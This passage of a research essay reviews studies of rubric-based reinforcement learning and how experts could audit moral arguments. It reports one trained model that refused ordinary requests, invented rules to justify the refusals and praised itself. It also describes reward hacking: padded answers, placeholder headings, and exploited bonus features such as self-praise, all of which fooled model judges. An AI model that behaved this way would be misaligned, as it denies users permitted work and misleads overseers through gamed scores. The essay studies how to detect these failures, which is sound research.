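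The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. The hospital rubric has a similar imbalance, with eight points for what an argument includes and two for what it avoids.

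The reversal may be smaller than it looks. The judges without the rubric had instructions to score five qualities before giving an overall rating, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. Those instructions favour the untrained model's shorter answers. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that give 22.5% of their weight to errors or things to avoid. The overall rating fell by 0.24 there, compared with 1.02 before, and where both sets of judges had a clear majority, those without the rubric preferred the untrained model only 57% of the time.

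*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the most important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. In its main experiment, training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of rubric it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then changed the reward without changing the wording of any criterion.

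| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 |
| Credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 36.7 |

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so the weighted sum caused part of it. Most of the loss remained, possibly because the rubrics omit important things.

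The same work includes a cheap test that a laboratory could run on a moral rubric before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. For moral arguments, a laboratory could test two similar edits separately: adding a mention of Kant and removing the central reason. If the first raises the reward and the second barely lowers it, the rubric needs revision before the laboratory pays philosophers to read the results.

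The reversal does not happen in every subject. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue, one of them only narrowly, and almost always preferred it in creative and other writing. A moral argument resembles medical advice in that padding can't replace the central point, but it is also a piece of writing, and nobody has tested which comparison better predicts how judges would respond to it.

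### Following the scores during training

These comparisons of trained and untrained models don't show when the damage began. Yang and colleagues graded their models every 20 steps with both the proxy grader and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

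A gold judge that is merely harsh can't produce this divergence, but one whose errors change as the model changes could. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is a constant target. With about half of the criteria left out, the average gold score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, but by less.

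Experts can't copy this protocol directly. A total of 300 readings spread over 30 checkpoints would give only ten per checkpoint. If each reading were graded pass or fail, experts would need about 80 readings at each of two checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in science, and about 3,600 at each for the fall in medicine. A sensible approach is to have a model judge score every checkpoint, and have experts assess only the checkpoint with the highest score and the one the laboratory wants to release.

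Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal that could help with timing and needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable the same model finds those answers when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Because the signal depends entirely on the rubric, it can't be used to find what the rubric omits.

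In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the start of hacking easier to locate by creating the weakness themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a reward of

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. Hacking begins, by their definition, at the first step where both the gap between reward and clean score and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature exceed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

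A four-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On an instruction-following task, it began using the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It tended to exploit a feature earlier if that feature had accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests a model would learn a show of balance or a confident "therefore" quite early, because good moral arguments often contain them. In five of the six runs, use of the feature then increased by at least 40% within 100 steps, so audits several hundred steps apart could miss the whole change.

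A laboratory can't use the same definition to detect a hack it hasn't thought of, because it has to know which feature to count. General-purpose benchmarks may not help much either. On a test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

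### When both scores rise

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how badly an outside model judge can fail. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled examples for training smaller judges, which then supplied rewards for other models. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first.

Training against the judges that gave immediate scores had a familiar result: the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. Giving one of these judges rubrics from the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but didn't prevent the hacking. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore poor evidence that a grader will stay reliable during training.

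With the judges that reasoned first, both scores rose, so the divergence test would not have detected a problem. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from one of the trained models, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and praised its own response. The gold judge kept giving high marks even after they rewrote its instructions to target this behavior. A different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the same model to a standard baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

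Anyone who read a few of these answers would have noticed the problem. This is a strong reason to include people in an audit even when several model judges agree, though the case is weaker for hacks that also persuade people. A missing step in a moral argument is much harder to spot than an unexplained refusal to write an essay.

### Human experts as outside judges

A few teams have asked people to judge rubric-trained models, and their results are more favourable. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and where all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan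 31 times and the original's twice. However, they preferred the trained model's plans for clarity only 43.7% of the time and for feasibility only 36.4%.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a medical agent on simulated consultations, using a rubric that covered six clinical qualities and deducted points for safety failures. Board-certified clinicians who didn't know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. In *EvoRubric* (2026), three annotators compared medical answers on 50 prompts. Excluding ties, they preferred the new method in 60.0% of comparisons with one other training method and 55.8% with another, mostly for conciseness and relevance. The comparisons didn't include the model before training, so they don't test whether training made it worse.

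People may be more forgiving judges than the models Mahmoud and colleagues used, but the training also differed. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, and their grader rejected a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws. They also stopped early, giving the experts plans from step 100 because a stronger model judge's score began to diverge from the proxy's near step 120. An outside judge had therefore already helped to choose the model the experts assessed. Human experts have not compared the answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the judges.

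### What the auditors' form should ask

In the easiest audit to design, experts mark answers against the training rubric. A doctor did this for 200 answer-criterion pairs in *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model. Measured by F1 agreement with the doctor, the training grader scored 0.81 out of 1 and a stronger grader scored 0.85. This kind of audit can find wrongly credited criteria, but not a gap that no criterion covers, like the one in the hospital argument.

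Marking against a rubric can also make experts less strict. Goel and colleagues' experts tended to credit a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, much as the weak graders did. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, which is some support for the items included but doesn't show what the rubric leaves out.

The audit therefore also needs a holistic rating. Auditors should give it before they see the rubric, because a list of criteria will probably direct their attention to what is on it. They would read the dilemma and the argument, give the argument one overall grade, and describe its most serious fault in one sentence. They would then open the rubric, mark each criterion, and note whether any criterion covers that fault.

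These made-up averages, all on a scale from 0 to 1, show what the laboratory could learn:

| Score | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy grader, using the rubric | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Experts, using the rubric | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Experts, overall grade | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The gap between the proxy's score and the experts' overall grade grows from 0.10 to 0.35. Wrongly credited criteria account for only 0.04 of that increase, the amount by which the difference between the first two rows grows. The rubric accounts for the other 0.21. Experts who used only the rubric would have reported a clear improvement while the arguments were getting worse.

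The sentence about the main fault helps the laboratory decide what to change. If a criterion covers the fault but the proxy grader gave the argument credit on it anyway, the laboratory needs a better grader. If no criterion covers the fault, the rubric needs a new criterion. If the grader marked the criterion correctly but other points outweighed it, the laboratory should change how it combines the criteria. Marking the rubric takes extra time, so the experts could do it for perhaps a third of the arguments and give overall grades for all of them.

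The main objection to holistic ratings is that they are noisier than rubric marks and more easily influenced by style. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared the same pairs of science answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where each had a consistent preference, one chose the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%. If philosophers differed that much, the result of an audit would depend mostly on which philosophers the laboratory hired.

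Ordinary noise is easier to deal with. Suppose quality varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.15, and an expert's ratings of the same argument have a standard deviation of 0.1 with the rubric and 0.2 without it. The holistic audit, which doesn't use the rubric, then needs nearly twice as many readings for the same precision. The extra readings are worthwhile if the rubric measures the wrong thing, because more readings with the rubric wouldn't correct for what it omits.

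Judges can still be swayed by style when they have a rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the judges with the rubric preferred the long, padded answers. Asking auditors to name a fault in the reasoning should help, because an auditor who only dislikes the tone will find it harder to name one.

A laboratory can also reduce the noise by having experts compare two arguments about the same dilemma, one from before training and one from after, without telling them which is which. If philosophers preferred the untrained model's arguments as strongly as the judges without a rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, about 25 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. That is 50 readings, or a little over eight hours of work. If the preference were as weak as the one on HealthBench, the same chance would require about 440 comparisons.

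## Rating studies: how far experts agree about arguments

If two philosophers give the same argument very different grades, an audit's result depends heavily on whom the laboratory hired. The closest study of this problem is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built to test language models as judges of philosophical arguments. Several people rated parts of it independently, so it also shows how far experts agree.

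### How the LMCA raters worked

Each item pairs a position text, which states or argues for a view, with a critique that tries to refute it. The positions come mostly from books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework, and their topics include ethics, politics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. The version in the team's 2025 paper has 951 critiques, about half written by language models, and 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The detailed agreement figures come from the 2025 version.

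Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What a score near 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse without the claims under attack |
| Strength | The critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | Almost none of it bears on the position |
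| Single issue | It pursues one objection |
| Overall | It refutes the position and is otherwise good |

The product of centrality and strength is meant to measure how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X lowers that to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Raters start their overall score from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes.

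The split between the two factors is often arbitrary. Suppose a critic objects that a voting system fails a certain test, and calls the test vital when it matters little. One rater may see this as a failed attack on a central point, while another sees it as a successful attack on a minor one. Their products should be similarly low, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product.

The raters didn't see each other's scores before giving their own. The rating screen hid who or what had written the critique, except during some early ratings. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the item, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation. The original rating stayed in the dataset.

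### Measuring the distance between two raters

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues take the absolute difference on each dimension and combine the differences with fixed weights:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

The weights add up to 1, so a distance of 0.1 means the ratings differ by a weighted average of a tenth of the scale. If the person whose ratings serve as the reference gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity scores count, weighted equally, because someone who doesn't understand a critique can't say much about its strength.

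One position text in the dataset is a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households if housing quotas fail. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Emery Cooper rated this critique 0.45 overall and Caspar Oesterheld rated it 0.13, which adds 0.16 to the distance between their ratings. Their products of centrality and strength were 0.5 and 0.2, which adds 0.06. Tiny differences in clarity and correctness bring the total to about 0.225.

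This total is smaller than the 0.32 gap between the overall scores because the two raters agreed on the minor dimensions. If raters differ only on the overall score and the product, and by the same amount on each, the gap between their overall scores is about 1.4 times the distance. An audit that relies on one overall grade will therefore probably show somewhat more disagreement than the LMCA figures do.

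### Before and after discussion

To test agreement more closely, Cooper, Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated the same 52 critiques, covering 19 positions. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, never just because others disagreed.

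The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. These figures slightly understate the disagreement, because each person's own rating is part of the average. With four raters, the distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger, so 0.069 becomes roughly 0.09.

Much of the improvement may not have needed a meeting. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best language-model judges' ratings as she rechecked, but thought they helped much less than looking again. An auditor should recheck without those ratings to stay independent of model judges.

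A second look by the same expert takes less expert time than a meeting. If all six raters attended throughout, the meetings took 42 to 48 hours of expert time, about as much as all the initial ratings would have taken at ten minutes each. An auditor who overlooks a flaw will usually grade the argument too high, and rechecking can also correct this bias, which extra readings can't do.

Agreement was weaker outside the test. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's by 0.151 on 103 and Kastner's by 0.159 on 127. These are the better figures for planning an audit in which each expert reads alone. GPT-5, the best model Cooper and colleagues tested, differed by about 0.21 on the same items.

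Ranking critiques seems easier than scoring them. Cooper and colleagues also measured how often a rater reversed the order of two critiques of the same position, weighting each reversal by the difference between the critiques' reference scores. Measured against the final average, the initial ratings scored between 0.007 and 0.024, while random guessing scored 0.173 on the larger dataset. The estimate is rough because few positions in the test had critiques of very different quality, but it supports having auditors compare arguments about the same dilemma.

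### The ceiling of 0.85

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings contain noise. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, so the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85.

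Squaring 0.85 gives 0.72, so about 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings reflects differences in quality as this group understands it, and the other 28% is noise. If two experts were each this noisy and their errors were independent, their ratings would correlate at about 0.72.

Correlations would probably be lower in an audit, because they depend on how much the arguments vary in quality. LMCA mixes strong critiques with many hopeless ones, and the average overall score is only a little above 0.3. The mix is partly artificial. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the weak critiques are mostly model-written, and judge models filtered the model-written ones before they entered the dataset. Arguments from one trained model are likely to vary less. If the standard deviation of quality were half as large and the noise were the same, the ceiling would fall from 0.85 to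 0.63, and the correlation between two experts from 0.72 to 0.39.

The noise in ratings may also vary across the scale. Cooper and colleagues found it harder to assign a precise strength between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near the ends. When one rater gave 0.01 and another 0.1, discussion usually uncovered a clear reason for the difference. In the middle range, two ratings could be nearly 0.3 apart without anyone finding a concrete reason. Most arguments in an audit of a competent model will probably fall in this middle range, where experts are likely to agree least.

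### Why the raters disagreed

Disagreements about what a text meant caused more lasting trouble than disagreements about philosophy. One position text was a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The raters debated whether the post concluded only that such beliefs still matter to people sympathetic to pragmatism, or also that pragmatism is compelling. On the second reading, an attack on the post's pragmatist starting point is much more central. The raters had this debate even though Oesterheld was on the team.

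Raters also differed over how much a critique has to spell out. One critique made a correct point, then gave an example so wrong that it made the critique more confusing. Some raters gave more credit than others for the initial point. Cooper and colleagues add that models occasionally seem to make a correct point by accident, then show in the next sentences that they haven't understood it.

The same problem would arise with the hospital argument from the first section. A generous auditor might think it obvious why a patient's right to information passes to the family and supply the missing step without noticing, while a stricter one would mark the gap. Unless the instructions settle which auditor is right, a model could learn to write vaguely and let generous readers complete its reasoning. Under LMCA's rule for ambiguous position texts, raters give most weight to the plausible reading that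 is worst for the critique. An audit could similarly grade an ambiguous argument mainly on its least favourable plausible reading.

A critique may also raise a point that anyone who held the position would already have considered. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in" and say it deserves little credit. The housing critique is an example, since someone who proposes relocating families presumably knows that this overrides their choice of where to live, but may not have given that choice enough weight. The four overall ratings of this critique were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

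Another difficulty is how much background knowledge to assume. One position text argues that selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Selecting the embryo harms no one in this sense, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that view intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong on its own. A rater who has the standard objections to the view in mind will give the critique a lower score.

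Finally, some critiques are intuition pumps, which are imagined cases meant to get the reader to share a reaction. One position text claims that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters scored this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper scored it 0.35.

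After the discussions, only three large disagreements remained among the 52 critiques. One was about the example involving legs, another was about how far the housing critique had already been taken into account, and in the third, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. But Cooper and colleagues counted most other large disagreements as resolved once no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, which is nearly a third of the scale.

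Intuition pumps are the most worrying cause of disagreement for an audit of moral arguments. Raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced their scores, and those intuitions are often connected to the conclusions they accept. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than interpretation, but LMCA covers many subjects besides ethics. The problem may be larger for moral arguments, which rely heavily on imagined cases.

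Better instructions can prevent some of the other disagreements. For each dilemma, a laboratory could tell auditors what the argument has to establish, which facts need no support and which standard objections the argument should address.

### A small group of colleagues

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the earlier version of LMCA and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later one, so a laboratory that measured its auditors against the dataset would mainly learn how closely they agree with her. The other ratings show that several people who know her work reach similar conclusions, but not that philosophers in general would.

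The four raters who completed the test wrote the paper together, and by August 2026 all of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They are likely to share assumptions about what makes a good argument, which would raise the agreement figures just as real insight would. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

Agreement after discussion is not independent evidence, because people can give way to a confident colleague while sincerely believing that the argument persuaded them. The instruction not to defer helps, and so does keeping the original ratings. A better check would be to have several experts who had not attended the meetings rate the same critiques. If their ratings were closer to the group's final average than to its initial average, the discussion probably improved the ratings rather than just bringing the group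 into agreement.

Hiding the source of a critique didn't always work. Cooper and colleagues say that it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. The model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team were almost always strong, so two raters who merely recognised the source could agree quite well about quality. An audit in which a model wrote every argument would lose whatever agreement came from this clue. But auditors who compare arguments from before and after training might learn to recognise the later style, which would undo the blinding.

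### How philosophers divide over verdicts

A more varied group of experts would bring more varied moral views. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online survey of professional philosophers, collected responses from 1,785 people, 23% of those invited. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
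| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56%, other 22% |
| Eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, animal products only 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |
| Which theory of ethics? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |

Respondents could choose more than one theory, so the last row adds up to more than 100%. Among those who took a side on the footbridge case, 28% would push and 72% wouldn't. Two of these respondents chosen at random would disagree 40% of the time.

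The LMCA raters seem to agree about arguments more than the surveyed philosophers agree about verdicts, but the survey covered a large international profession and LMCA only a handful of colleagues, who might also agree about the footbridge case. Better evidence comes from one item in the rating test, where raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still came to agree closely on the critique's strength. To find out how common this is, someone would need to ask a mixed group of philosophers for both their verdicts and their ratings of the arguments.

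The survey also shows a risk of using a small panel. If a laboratory chose three auditors at random from the philosophers who took a side on the footbridge case, all three would agree on the case 39% of the time. The laboratory might then mistake their shared opinion about an argument for a sign of the argument's quality.

### Order and wording

Even a single philosopher's verdict can change with how a case is presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which expertise would offer some protection. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other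 subjects.

Every participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar, in random order, and rated the action in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case, the character diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the character either pushes someone into its path or drops them through a trapdoor. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

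Across all participants, diverting the boxcar received an average rating of 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Group and cases | Same rating, diverting first | Same rating, diverting second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, diverting and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, diverting and dropping | 46% | 70% |
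| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order effect looks larger for ethics specialists, but this comparison included only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the specialists were less affected. The reflection condition roughly doubled the time people took without reducing the effect. Being familiar with the cases or reporting a stable opinion about them beforehand did not reduce it either.

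Wording mattered even more. Participants also chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, or made a similar choice about a nuclear accident. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved.

The evidence about general principles is less consistent. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases seemed to change whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. Of those who saw the diverting case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of the others. The later study did not reproduce this difference; its figures were 59% and 62%. Philosophers' general commitments may therefore be steadier than their reactions to particular cases.

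Ethicists may also resist some wording effects better than lay people, but the evidence is weak. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) describes a preregistered experiment in which moral philosophers and lay people each judged five scenarios with favourable or unfavourable wording. The wording affected both groups overall, but one contrast, between saving five swimmers and killing a fisherman, significantly affected only the lay people. Wiegmann later told Schwitzgebel that this result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several effects.

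All these experiments measured quick verdicts on cases. An auditor spends perhaps ten minutes on the reasoning in one argument, so argument ratings may well be more stable. But rating an intuition pump still means reacting to an imagined case, and an auditor reads many arguments in a row. If every auditor reads them in the same order, any order effect will push their grades in the same direction and look like agreement.

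A laboratory should shuffle the arguments separately for each auditor and mix those from different checkpoints. If auditors read all the early arguments before the late ones, an order effect could look like a change in the model. Shuffling turns most of this bias into noise, which more readings can reduce. The laboratory could also repeat a few arguments, some distance apart, to measure how much an auditor's grades for the same argument vary.

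### Agreement in other studies of argument quality

Computer scientists have collected ratings of arguments for years, mostly short texts from social media, debate websites and student essays. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 such datasets, describes agreement between raters as generally moderate. It argues that even judgments of logical quality can differ for good reasons, so researchers should keep individual ratings instead of reducing them to one label treated as correct.

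The LMCA figures look better, but a direct comparison isn't possible because the LMCA raters had more expertise, more time, a much longer rubric and a shared background, and nobody has tested these factors separately. A laboratory can give its raters the same time and rubric, but it shouldn't choose raters who share a background just to improve its agreement figures.

Only 24 of the 103 datasets in the review include individual ratings, and only five record the raters' own stance on the issue. In three datasets, the researchers excluded people whose ratings didn't match the others'. That guards against careless work, but it also removes careful dissenters and makes agreement look higher than it was. A laboratory that screens auditors should test whether they can find planted errors rather than whether they agree with the existing panel.

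### Combining ratings

Averaging is the simplest way to handle disagreement, and it works well when differences are random but badly when one auditor has noticed something the others missed. Suppose three auditors give the hospital argument 0.8, and a fourth gives it 0.4 because she sees that the right belonged to the patient. The average is 0.7 and the median, which ignores extreme scores, is 0.8, so using either would treat her discovery as random variation.

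Discussion gives her a chance to explain. Suppose two auditors read each argument and discuss it whenever only one of them flags a flaw. As in earlier sections, each catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 22.5% of sound arguments, and their mistakes are independent. If discussion always reaches the right answer, the pair catches 84% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound arguments. If the more forceful person wins regardless of who is right, the pair's rates stay at 60% and 22.5%, and the money the laboratory spent on discussion is wasted.

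In the favourable case, measuring a 20% flaw rate to within five points would require reading about 407 arguments twice each and holding around 150 discussions. At ten minutes per reading and per discussion, that is about 187 hours of expert time, compared with 383 hours for auditors who work alone.

Discussion can't catch the 16% of flawed arguments that both auditors pass, because the auditors have no disagreement to discuss. The pair should therefore also recheck a random sample of the arguments they agreed on. They shouldn't know which checkpoint an argument came from until they have finished. The laboratory should keep both the original and the revised ratings, as Cooper and colleagues did. The original ratings show how far the experts agree independently, while the revised ones are probably a better guide to an argument's quality.

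When discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, the laboratory can report each school of thought's ratings separately. In this made-up example, it splits 300 readings evenly between two checkpoints and two groups of auditors.

| Auditors | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Deontologists | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both groups | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model has moved towards one group's idea of a good argument, although the overall average shows no change. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, the change within each group has a margin of error of about 0.08, so 300 readings are just enough to detect it. With four schools instead of two, the margin would be about 0.11. Each group also needs several auditors so that the laboratory can distinguish a school's standards from one person's.

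Ethical schools are a crude way to divide auditors, because many philosophers don't belong to just one. In the PhilPapers Survey, about 15% gave a combined answer to the question about ethical theories. Asking auditors for their own verdict on each dilemma after they have graded the argument may be more informative. The laboratory can then compare grades from auditors who share the argument's verdict with grades from auditors who reject it. If the first group gives the same arguments much higher grades, the auditors are partly grading the verdict. If that difference grows during training, the model may be learning to write for readers who already agree with its verdicts.

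## Comparison studies: experts against machine graders and lay readers

Language models and lay readers are cheaper than experts, so expert readings are worth paying for only if experts notice flaws that the others miss. Researchers have compared both groups with experts but have rarely asked all three to read the same arguments.

### A hidden "ought"

The mock proof in the first section shows where a machine grader went wrong. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The critique that misled Claude Opus 4 was that the first premise already contains an "ought".

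One way to test whether a premise makes a moral claim is to ask who could accept it. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise, and so can someone who thinks nobody is ever morally obliged to do anything. Accepting the premise about her belief therefore doesn't commit a person to any moral view.

The premise that all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true fails this test. Anyone who grants that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, but denies that he ought to, must reject the premise. The "ought" enters the argument through this premise, which is easy to miss because the premise doesn't mention morality and would make no moral claim if she had opinions only about the weather.

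Cooper and colleagues print the experts' ratings of the mistaken critique and the model's full reasoning.

| Dimension | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model's ratings agreed with the experts' on the dimensions that don't depend on the logical point. Its written reasoning correctly described the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief as grammatically descriptive, which is most of the right answer. But it then described the premise as one that "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of the belief, and called this a well-known fallacy. The rest of the reasoning followed the rubric, multiplying a centrality of 1.0 by a strength of 0.9. On the weighted distance described in the previous section, the model's rating was 0.73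 from Emery Cooper's, three times its average distance of 0.24, while Chi Nguyen's was 0.045 from Cooper's.

The mistaken critique closely resembles a correct one. It is right that the proof fails and that a premise hides an "ought", but it identifies the wrong premise. It would get full credit under a rubric criterion such as "points out that a premise already contains a moral claim", though an expert who works through the argument gives it almost none.

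Newer models may well get this item right. Cooper and colleagues called the error fairly typical of models in 2025, which often reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Putting examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. Switching on a model's built-in reasoning mode made little difference. It lowered the ranking error described in the previous section from 0.099 to 0.094 for Claude Opus 4 but raised it from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Random guessing scores 0.173.

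Some graders from that period did much worse. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, ranked critiques no better than chance. A compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.131, slightly closer to chance than to GPT-5's 0.080. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs and the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A model that grades medical rubrics well may therefore still be a poor judge of philosophy.

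### Training a judge on expert ratings

If the problem is that models are trained on few expert judgments of arguments, training them on more should help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing its reasoning. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so the same critique always received the same rating.

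Training moved those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalises small errors much less than large ones. The method needs only the expert's ratings, not the reasoning behind them, which would take far longer to write down. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a judge on each training set.

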